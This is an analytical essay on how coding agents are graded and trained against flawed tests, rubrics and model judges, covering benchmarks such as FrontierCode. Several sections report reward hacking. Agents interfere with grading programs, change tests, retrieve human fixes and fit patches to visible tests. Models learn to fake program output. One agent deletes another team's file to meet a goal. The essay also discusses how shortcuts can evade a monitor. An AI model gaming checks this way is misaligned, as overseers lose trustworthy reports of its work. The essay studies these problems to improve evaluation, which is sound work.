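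Those gains are modest, and they come from models that are weak by current standards. A lab with a stronger model could get many of the same benefits by choosing tasks the model solves about half the time. If every patch in a group passes, though, even CodeLift provides no training signal favoring the best one.

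## What do models learn when trained on flawed tests?

A wrong test result in an evaluation distorts a score that someone can later correct, but in training it changes the model. The harm depends partly on how often the tests are wrong and partly on whether the model can learn to produce the patches they misjudge.

### Random errors weaken the signal

As before, let $a$ be the false acceptance rate and $b$ the false rejection rate. Let $s$ now be the probability that a model writes a correct patch for a particular task. The expected reward follows the earlier formula for an observed score:

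$$E[r]=(1-b)\,s+a\,(1-s)=a+(1-a-b)\,s$$

What matters in training, however, is how each patch compares with the average. Let $J=1-a-b$. A correct patch earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. Subtracting $E[r]$ from each gives the expected advantage, leaving out any division by the standard deviation:

$$\text{correct: } J\,(1-s)\qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -J\,s$$

With perfect tests, $J$ is 1. In the earlier example ($s$ = 0.7, $a$ = 40%, $b$ = 5%), $J$ is 0.55, which shrinks the advantage of a correct patch from 0.30 to 0.165 and that of a wrong patch from −0.70 to −0.385. Training still favours correct patches, but about half as strongly. If $J$ were zero, the rewards would carry no information about correctness, and if it were negative, training would make the model worse.

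Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this by randomly corrupting the rewards of a small Qwen model as it learned to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative. Their theory predicts that a model trained with a positive $J$ will eventually become as accurate as one trained on perfect rewards, but more slowly.

Real training runs stop long before they reach the long-run result that the simple formula describes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the scores from Rad and colleagues' experiment at $J=0.3$. The model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. False acceptances did more damage at the same $J$, which the formula doesn't predict. Models also differ in how much noise they can tolerate.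 In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, flipping the rewards for 40% of maths questions lowered a Qwen model's score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

### Errors that a model can repeat

The calculation assumes that test errors don't depend on what is in the patch, but tests that miss a bug miss it every time a model writes it.

To allow for this, sort a model's patches by behaviour. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of patches with behaviour $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the tests accept them. The expected advantage of that behaviour is

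$$q_k-\sum_j \pi_j q_j$$

Any behaviour that passes more often than average becomes more common, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts fix a bug completely, 30% fix only the case described in the issue, and 50% fix nothing. Weak tests accept the first two kinds and reject the third. Here $a$ is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, and $b$ is zero, so $J$ is 0.625, well above zero. But complete and partial fixes both have an advantage of 0.5, so the reward doesn't favour complete ones. If the two grow in proportion, the model will end up passing every time but fixing the bug completely only 40% of the time. The outcome could be worse, because in Rad and colleagues' model, when several solutions earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others, which here would be the partial fix.

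Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker designed to make specific errors. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as usual. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models stopped improving because nearly all their answers earned a reward by about step 50.

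The researchers also made the checker accept any output containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the success rate was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model still did mostly sound arithmetic and added the word. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which would happen.

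### An experiment with real weak tests

Egashira and colleagues added those errors deliberately, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already in the tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Weak tests are common in pull-request training data too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which, for at least 25% of the R2E-Gym tasks examined, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

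Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to the model's ability. On problems not used in training, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang's upper bound for the gap was 0.75 points. This comparison also used the extra tests for grading, which if anything should have favoured the copy trained on them.

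Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed real bugs in 47.57%. Overly strict extra tests therefore don't fully explain the failures. The share with real bugs was similar or higher for two other small models. But the models already made these mistakes before training, and the mistakes didn't become more common during it. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests.

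The result is reassuring only within narrow limits, because the problems were short, the models were tiny, and 400 steps may be too few for a bad habit to develop. The wrong programs also had little in common, so the models may have had no general trick to learn.

A small amount of sampling before training could show which problems will produce most of the false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each problem later produced. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those rewards.

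Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is not, in general, enough to reveal which accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to audit a sample by other means.

### Does training on tests produce shallow fixes?

SWE-ABS suggests that training on flawed tests teaches models to write shallow fixes. A shallow fix handles the case in the issue but misses related ones, like the partial fixes in the example above. The paper's strengthened tests rejected many such patches. But this shows only that models write shallow fixes, which they might have done before any training on tests. People write them too, as the student programmers in Smith and colleagues' study did.

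Comparing models doesn't show whether training on tests makes fixes shallower, because the models differ in too many other ways. If such training did have that effect, one might expect newer models, which are probably trained more heavily, to have a larger share of wrong patches among those that pass. SWE-ABS estimated a smaller share for Claude 4.5 Opus than for the older Llama 4 Scout, but METR's maintainers compared two Claude models and found more functional errors among the newer one's passing patches.

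There is still good reason to worry more about pull requests than about MBPP, because contributors' tests often have the same weakness of checking little beyond the example in the issue. A model could therefore be rewarded on thousands of tasks for making the example work and stopping there, and could learn to do this as a general habit. However, Together AI saw its agent start to consider unusual inputs during training on tests. Hiding the tests gives a model some incentive to be thorough, because it can't see which inputs they will check.

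Showing that flawed tests cause incomplete fixes would require repeating Zhang's experiment on pull requests with a stronger model and longer training. Two copies of the model would attempt the same tasks with the same amount of computing, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by strengthened tests that people had checked for fairness. Reviewers who didn't know which copy had written a patch would look for incomplete fixes among the passing patches, before training and at several points during it. If incomplete fixes became more common only in the copy trained on the original tests, across several runs, the tests would be the likely cause. If they were equally common in both copies from the start, the tests would only be failing to correct an existing weakness.

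Nobody seems to have studied what models learn from flawed tests yet. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of the tests used for coding agents, but no studies of how errors in those tests affect training.

### Filtering out badly made tasks

A developer can also remove bad tasks before training begins. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team checks whether each task's instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match the instruction. The test that required a programmer's typo fails the second check.

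A language model judge answers both questions. It receives the task, the tests and a working copy of the repository, where it can read files and run commands. It typically takes 24 to 37 turns to reach a verdict. It judges each task several times, and the majority verdict counts. The team compared these verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of positive human labels that the judge also gave.

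| Judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2% / 89.6% | 72.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples and the reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

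The judge recognises clear instructions well but is much less reliable at assessing tests, since it has to infer from the code what they check. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, 21–27% of the tasks it approved on that question, depending on the version, had tests that people considered mismatched. Filtering with this judge should therefore improve a dataset but still leave many bad tasks.

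The team also compared the judge's verdicts with how often a Qwen model solved each SWE-rebench task. Badly made tasks were far more common among those the model never solved. Developers who favor unsolved tasks, assuming they are the hardest and so the most valuable, will therefore collect many broken ones.

A task that no rollout solves provides no training signal, so it mostly wastes computing power. A broken task that the model solves occasionally could do more harm, because GRPO weights rare passes more heavily. If one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each pass when seven of the eight pass. The extra weight is appropriate if the task is hard but fair. But if the tests require a function name that isn't in the issue, the rare pass probably comes from a lucky guess, a memorised patch or a copied answer.

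The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. The model trained on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team plots these results as training curves but gives no exact gains in its discussion, so it is hard to say how much the filter helped.

### Passing without solving the task

A partial fix is usually an honest mistake, whereas reward hacking means the agent gets the reward without doing the work, for example by finding the human solution or interfering with the tests. Tests that check only the final code can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one.

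The Qwen Team removed later commits from the repositories used in its training tasks and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed a Qwen-Turbo agent's actions on those tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
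| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Interfering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate than usual. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the behaviours less rewarding. Agents may also resort to shortcuts when they are stuck, so a shortcut could raise the chance of passing a hard task and still be associated with failure. Searching a project's history can be legitimate, since programmers do it to learn why code looks the way it does. With the later commits removed, the history shouldn't contain the fix.

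Rollouts that retrieved the solution were rare, but they passed 12 points more often than average, so training would tend to make retrieval more common.

A model can also learn to cheat from examples. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that hadn't seen the examples also learned to hack, but their real performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

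### What happened when Qwen monitored the agent

To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen Team had a monitor read the whole record of each rollout and penalise steps that matched a list of known shortcuts. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer checked recent rollouts for new shortcuts and added them to the list.

The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor. A solution that passes the tests is "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't. The last column shows the sum of the two, which is the ordinary benchmark score. Each cell gives the figure for the model trained without the monitor, then with it.

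| Benchmark | Clean solutions | Hacked solutions | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The unmonitored model had a higher pass rate on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would have wrongly chosen it. More than half of its passes on Verified were hacked. Its clean solutions also became much rarer late in training, even though its pass rate could remain high.

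Some of the rise in clean solutions from 40.22% to 60.53% probably comes from the monitored model using abilities it already had, because a hacked pass counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model became 20 points better at programming.

A bigger problem is that the same monitor was used both to penalise shortcuts and to measure them. If the model learned shortcuts that the monitor couldn't recognise, they would count as clean solutions. The regular updates make this less likely but can't rule it out. A better check would be to run both models in a sealed environment with no solution to find, or to have people who hadn't worked on the monitor review a sample of the clean passes.

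### How often do current agents cheat?

Cheating rates vary widely among current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

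The margins of error are large. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the list therefore mean little, but the difference between 4% and 50% is real.

These figures aren't comparable with Qwen's, because Gray Swan uses different tasks and a broader definition of cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This met the stated goal but didn't involve copying a patch or fooling a test. A low score is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the same model would look up a human fix if one were available.

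Detection is also imperfect. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its tool reported, including cases on SWE-bench Verified, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

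Cheating learned in training can also spread to other behaviour. 东方财富网 mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment. It isn't clear that ordinary weak tests carry the same risk. Zhang points out that the wrong programs these tests accept look like honest attempts, and the MBPP experiment did not test whether rewarding them affects anything besides the model's code.

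## Can rubrics, adaptive tests or model judges grade better?

FrontierCode is a benchmark designed to grade patches the way a maintainer would. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, written by more than 20 of the projects' maintainers. Each task took over 40 hours, so the set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

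The maintainers picked the tasks by hand, drawing on free-form requests and on changes that had taken several pull requests. A prompt has a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, plus the project's general rules for testing and style. The model has to infer the rest, as a new contributor would.

### Blockers and weights

Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging a patch. A criterion is a blocker if the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. Blockers cover correctness, but can also cover speed or unnecessary changes. Non-blockers cover qualities like readability.

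Let $c_i$ be 1 if a patch meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight, and let $B$ be the set of blockers. One can write the score as

$$\text{score}=\prod_{b\in B}c_b\;\times\;\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the blockers carry 60% of the weight. A patch that meets all of them and half of the rest (by weight) scores 0.8, but missing any blocker would reduce its score to 0.

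The weights have little effect. Cognition (2026) reported on X that Claude Sonnet 5 met every blocker in 57.6% of its attempts at the full set and had an average score of 53.8%. The patches that passed therefore averaged about 93% (53.8 / 57.6). FrontierCode is still close to a pass/fail benchmark, with a longer list of requirements, and it has the same problem with near misses as METR's yes/no verdicts.

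Claude Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode scores at launch, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The newsletter Latent Space contrasted the 13.4% with scores above 50% on SWE-bench-style benchmarks, and took it as a sign that coding is much less "solved" than those benchmarks imply. But this compares the hardest third of FrontierCode with the whole of other benchmarks, and the same model also scored above 50% on the full FrontierCode set.

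### What the grader checks

FrontierCode combines six methods:

| Method | What the grader does | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Runs tests supplied with the task | Every test passes |
| Commands | Builds the project and runs its own checks | The command reports no error |
| Adapted tests | Has a model fit the tests to the submitted patch, then runs them | The adapted tests pass |
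| Tests on the old code | Runs the agent's own tests on the code from before the fix | The tests fail |
| Scope limits | Checks which files changed and by how much | The changes stay within the limits |
| Model review | Has a model compare the patch with a written criterion | The model's rating is high enough |

Adapted tests address the problem in the Pylint task, where a correct patch fails unless it includes a function called `get_annotation`. If a patch calls the function `read_annotation`, Cognition's tool, mutagent, can change the name in the test and run the same check. The result still comes from running the code, not directly from a model's opinion.

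The model's edits could also hide a real failure. Mutagent can edit the patched program as well as the tests, and a careless edit to the program could repair the agent's mistake. A sensible precaution would be to let the tool change names and message wording but never inputs or expected results. Lu, Pan and colleagues don't give an error rate for mutagent, so it's hard to say how often its edits hide real failures.

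Running the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail, helps check whether they detect the original problem. But a test can easily fail there for another reason. If it imports a newly created function, it will fail because the old code doesn't have that function, even if the test never checks what the function does. SWE-Factory's `to_bool` task had the same weakness.

Scope limits are easy to apply and give consistent results, but they need careful design. Goel and colleagues found that most of the extra lines in models' patches were tests and documentation, so a simple line limit could penalise an agent for testing its work. A limit on which files may change could also reject a valid fix made in a place the task's author did not anticipate.

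Of these methods, only model review can assess readability or design directly, but model reviewers make mistakes, as the Qwen Team's judge did when it assessed tests. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers agreed with 74% of the fault categories that AI investigators flagged, and the engineers also found additional faults. The investigators were assessing tasks, though, and judging the style of a patch may be harder.

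NIST suggests a way to develop such reviewers. When it built a system to find cheating, it deliberately started with models that flagged too much, checked the flagged cases by hand and refined the rubric to reduce false alarms. One crude early rule flagged any successful solution that differed from the expected one. That is a good use of a reference patch because a difference leads to a closer look rather than deciding the grade.

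### Trying to break the grader

SWE-bench validates its tests using only the old code and the reference patch. FrontierCode also requires task authors to test other patches. Each author acts as a lazy or malicious programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. If one passes, the grader is too weak. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the grader is too strict. Devin, an AI coding agent, also looks for ways to cheat the grader.

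To check that the rubric gives better patches higher scores, the author writes four solutions intended to score at different levels between 0% and 100%. An experienced developer and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

These checks would probably have caught the Pylint problem, because an author writing an alternative fix would likely have given the function another name or done without it. They would be less likely to reveal mistakes the author never thought of. Patches from many different models can help reveal those mistakes, and *SWEPATCHTEST* shows how to use such patches.

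For each of its 619 tasks, Lu, Wang and colleagues collected an average of 45 patches that pass the official tests and 89 that fail them. A new set of tests gets credit for task $i$ only if it meets three conditions:

$$\text{JVR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,g_i=1,\;w_i=1,\;c_i=1\,]$$

JVR stands for joint validation rate. $g_i$ is 1 if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, $w_i$ is the share of wrong patches the tests reject, and $c_i$ is the share of correct patches the tests accept. The $\mathbf{1}$ counts a task only if all three equal 1.

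GPT-5.6-sol's leading score of 9.21% has a 95% interval of about 7.0% to 11.5%. Its tests rejected every wrong patch on 47.66% of tasks and accepted every correct one on 28.59%. These conditions are so strict that tests that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 134 patches right on only about 26% of tasks. The low score therefore shows that models rarely write tests that one could trust with any patch, though most of their verdicts could still be right.

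The labels come from the official tests, so the researchers used a model and manual review to remove tasks whose tests were weak or tied to one implementation. Labels from maintainers would be better but much more expensive.

Lu, Wang and colleagues also used the measurements to choose examples of good test writing for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training roughly tripled the model's JVR and improved its repairs on three versions of SWE-bench.

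### Two patches with the same behaviour

One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that starts a warning message with the text `warning:` and sends it to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It must then use the function for every warning in the program.

Some warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function:

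```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 instead consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

A user would see the same output, so an ordinary test of the program's behaviour would accept both versions. FrontierCode gives the second version zero because using the function for the whole message is a blocker.

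The maintainer has a practical reason to prefer the first version. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will put the first line in the file and the rest on the screen. An automated test could make that change and check that the whole message reaches the file. It would also accept other good solutions, such as putting the entire message in one long string.

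Whether the flaw deserves a zero is more debatable. The instructions say to use the function in every instance of a warning. This could mean every line of the message, but Opus 4.8 did use the function once for each warning. A human reviewer would probably leave a comment, and the contributor could fix the flaw in a few minutes. If the criterion were a non-blocker, the patch would lose only part of its score.

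So the criterion measures a real aspect of quality, but whether it is a blocker depends on the maintainer's judgement, and maintainers often disagree, as METR's 68% acceptance rate for human patches showed. One could measure this disagreement by having a second maintainer from the same project mark the blockers independently. Lu, Pan and colleagues don't report such a test. Their reviewers check each rubric but don't necessarily maintain the project.

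A maintainer's taste matters if the question is whether that project would merge the patch. Using dozens of projects also reduces the influence of any one maintainer. But a low score on a single task is weak evidence that a patch is bad.

### Did errors really fall by 81%?

Lu, Pan and colleagues make two different claims about FrontierCode's accuracy. In their summary, they say that its rate of false positives (wrong patches that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later, they say that it has 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which would also include false negatives (correct patches that fail).

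A reduction in false acceptances isn't enough to show that a grader is accurate, since a grader that rejected every patch would have none. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 100 patches and wrongly rejects 50. Cutting false acceptances by 81% would leave 19, but if the 50 false rejections remained, total errors would fall from 150 to 69, a reduction of only 54%.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct patch. The post says that a grader shouldn't penalise correct solutions, and acknowledges that the two `LOG_WARNING()` patches behave the same. The zero for Opus 4.8 is a false rejection if "correct" means that the program works, but it is right if "correct" means that the maintainer would merge the patch. The post says that the comparison is based on an analysis of agents' attempts, but doesn't say which definition that analysis used.

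SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to beat on accuracy, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A big improvement is plausible given how much work went into FrontierCode, but I would put little weight on the exact figure until someone outside the company behind FrontierCode has checked a sample of verdicts.

Outside checks are hard because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Cognition does let other developers have their models evaluated. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes the scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Epoch AI also notes that the models run in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the scores don't compare the models alone.

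Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's own model with its score of 50.0% on the 100 main tasks of FrontierCode 1.1, "within one point" (the equivalent of one task) of Claude Fable 5.1.

### What changed in version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version that came out in October. It uses 55% more repositories, has 43% more blockers, and includes more kinds of work, such as security fixes. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

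The new version puts more emphasis on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should be able to infer even though the prompt doesn't state them. For example, a prompt might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent would fix both. Grading on unstated requirements targets the shallow fixes that SWE-ABS found, but it can also make a task unfair. Brand and Denain considered the negative-minutes case unfair, but a FrontierCode author could reasonably count it as a test of thoroughness.

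In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its reviews often found missed edge cases in the projects' solutions, and one audit found a security vulnerability. This is strong evidence that merged patches can be improved. It doesn't mean that 80% of them were wrong, since an author may also have changed a solution because the task had changed.

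| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst models in the table grew from about 11 points to 28, so the new version separates them much better. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. But SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and its lead over Kimi K3 barely changed, from 5.8 points to 6.2. That lead should have shrunk if Cognition's training had mainly fitted SWE-2 to the older tasks in version 1.1. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing a result that makes its own model look worse.

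### Rubrics as a training reward

A rubric can rank patches that all pass the tests, which neither a binary reward nor CodeLift can do. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, tried this at the phone maker vivo. A model writes a rubric for each issue, listing the files that are probably relevant, the kind of edit required, and limits on wasted steps. A second model then gives each completed rollout a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

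$$R=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, failed rollouts earn up to 0.2 and successful ones earn at least 0.8. As in Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a mistake by the judge can't rank a failure above a success.

However, the judge can have far more influence than this formula suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If every rollout in a group passes, each advantage is

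$$A_i=\frac{(1-\gamma)(s_i-\bar s)}{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average rubric score and $\sigma_s$ is its standard deviation. The $\gamma$ cancels out. Suppose two of eight passing rollouts have a rubric score of 0.9 and the other six have 0.8. With $\gamma=0.8$, their rewards are 0.98 and 0.96, which are almost equal. But their advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two rollouts had passed the tests and six had failed. A small and possibly arbitrary preference by the judge therefore has as much effect as the difference between success and failure. Leaving out the division would avoid this.

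Han and colleagues compared their reward with test results alone, starting from the same trained models:

| Model size | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 61.1% | 63.5% |

These scores are on SWE-bench Verified, where the gains equal about 13 and 12 tasks. The models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. The gains are small, so repeating the training might change them noticeably, but they are similar in size to those from CodeLift and Behavioral Self-Rewarding.

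In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues used rubrics to choose training examples at ByteDance. At regular points in each rollout, their agent proposes several ways to continue, and a judge picks the best. The judge weighs four criteria equally: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning well and avoiding careless errors. A rollout becomes a training example only if its final patch passes the tests.

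The researchers collected 500 such rollouts and trained a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Its score on Verified rose from 28.0% to 42.6% when the judge chose among five possible actions at each step, compared with 36.6% when only the tests selected the examples. It also finished in slightly fewer steps and made fewer errors, such as opening files that don't exist.

A judge can help improve a model that is better at programming than the judge is. In another experiment, the starting model solved 48.0% of Verified, while the judge solved 43%. Training with the judge raised the model's score to 50.6%, while training on examples selected only by tests lowered it to 46.8%.

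However, the judge could see the human reference patch, as in Behavioral Self-Rewarding, so some of the gain may come from the patch rather than the rubric. Testing one judge with only the patch and another with only the rubric would show how much each contributes.

These rubrics mostly reward a good way of working, and the researchers evaluated the models mainly by whether their patches passed the tests. So we can't tell from the experiments whether training with rubrics produces code that maintainers would rather merge. Testing that would require maintainers to review patches from versions of a model trained with and without rubrics, without knowing which version wrote each patch.

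### Tasks written for the purpose

OpenAI calls for purpose-written tasks because people write issues and pull requests as part of a conversation, so the description, the code and the tests don't always match.

FrontierCode partly answers that call, although its tasks still come from real projects. Datacurve's DeepSWE is another example, but the *TestJack* audit found underspecified prompts in about a quarter of its tasks. Writing tasks specifically for an evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee that they are fair.

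Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids ambiguity by specifying its tasks in detail. In one task, which Cognition quotes, the model must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists what the new version must support and how it will be graded. The code must run at least 5,000 times as fast as the existing library and give valid results when compared with it, so grading correctness doesn't require a human patch.

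Cognition objects that such prompts leave little for the model to infer, while real users often give informal instructions. Both types of task are useful, because detailed prompts make it fairer to attribute a failure to the model and brief ones test whether the model understands what people want.

FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses human work as a baseline to beat. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that each of its 48 tasks is based on a computer science paper, with the code for the paper's main contribution deleted. An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each, and GPT-6 Astra on 22. This approach only works where one can measure which solution is better, as with the benchmarks for faster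 code.

### Choosing between the graders

The options differ mainly in which errors they reduce and how much human work they require:

| Grader | Cost | Wrong patches that pass | Correct patches that fail | Dependence on the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from the pull request | Very low | Common | Common on some tasks | High |
| Strengthened tests | About $2.50 per task for SWE-ABS | Fewer | Probably more | High |
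| Adapted tests | Model use for each patch | Possibly more | Fewer | Lower for names, but not for behaviour |
| Model review with a rubric | Model use for each patch | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | High if the judge sees the patch |
| Maintainer-written tasks with mixed checks | Over 40 hours per task | Probably fewer | Unclear, especially for style | Lower |

None of these graders can reliably detect a copied solution from the final patch alone. FrontierCode's rewritten references may help, because a copy of the original pull request could now fail. But developers also have to control what an agent can find while it works. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the project's history, giving the agent a new repository with a single commit, and blocking access to GitHub in its version of the benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding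 tool, points out that removing the history isn't always right, because some evaluations are meant to test how well agents use it. FrontierCode 1.1 allows legitimate internet use but gives a score of zero to runs flagged for looking up the solution.

Model judges also add a new way to game the evaluation, because an agent could learn to write code or comments that get high ratings without being better. This matters most in training, where the agent gets thousands of chances to learn what raises the rating. Keeping some human reviewers whose verdicts never affect the reward would help developers notice if the judge's ratings began to diverge from the quality of the code.

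FrontierCode's approach takes too much labor for most training data. At 40 hours per task, the 807,693 environments in SWE-Universe would take more than 32 million hours. Developers will continue to depend on automatic graders for training, but they could run adapted tests when a patch fails only because of a name, and use model review only on patches that pass. Paying maintainers is much more reasonable for an evaluation with 100 or 200 tasks. Two maintainers per project could grade the same sample of patches, which would add relatively little to the cost and show how much of a score depends on who wrote the rubric.
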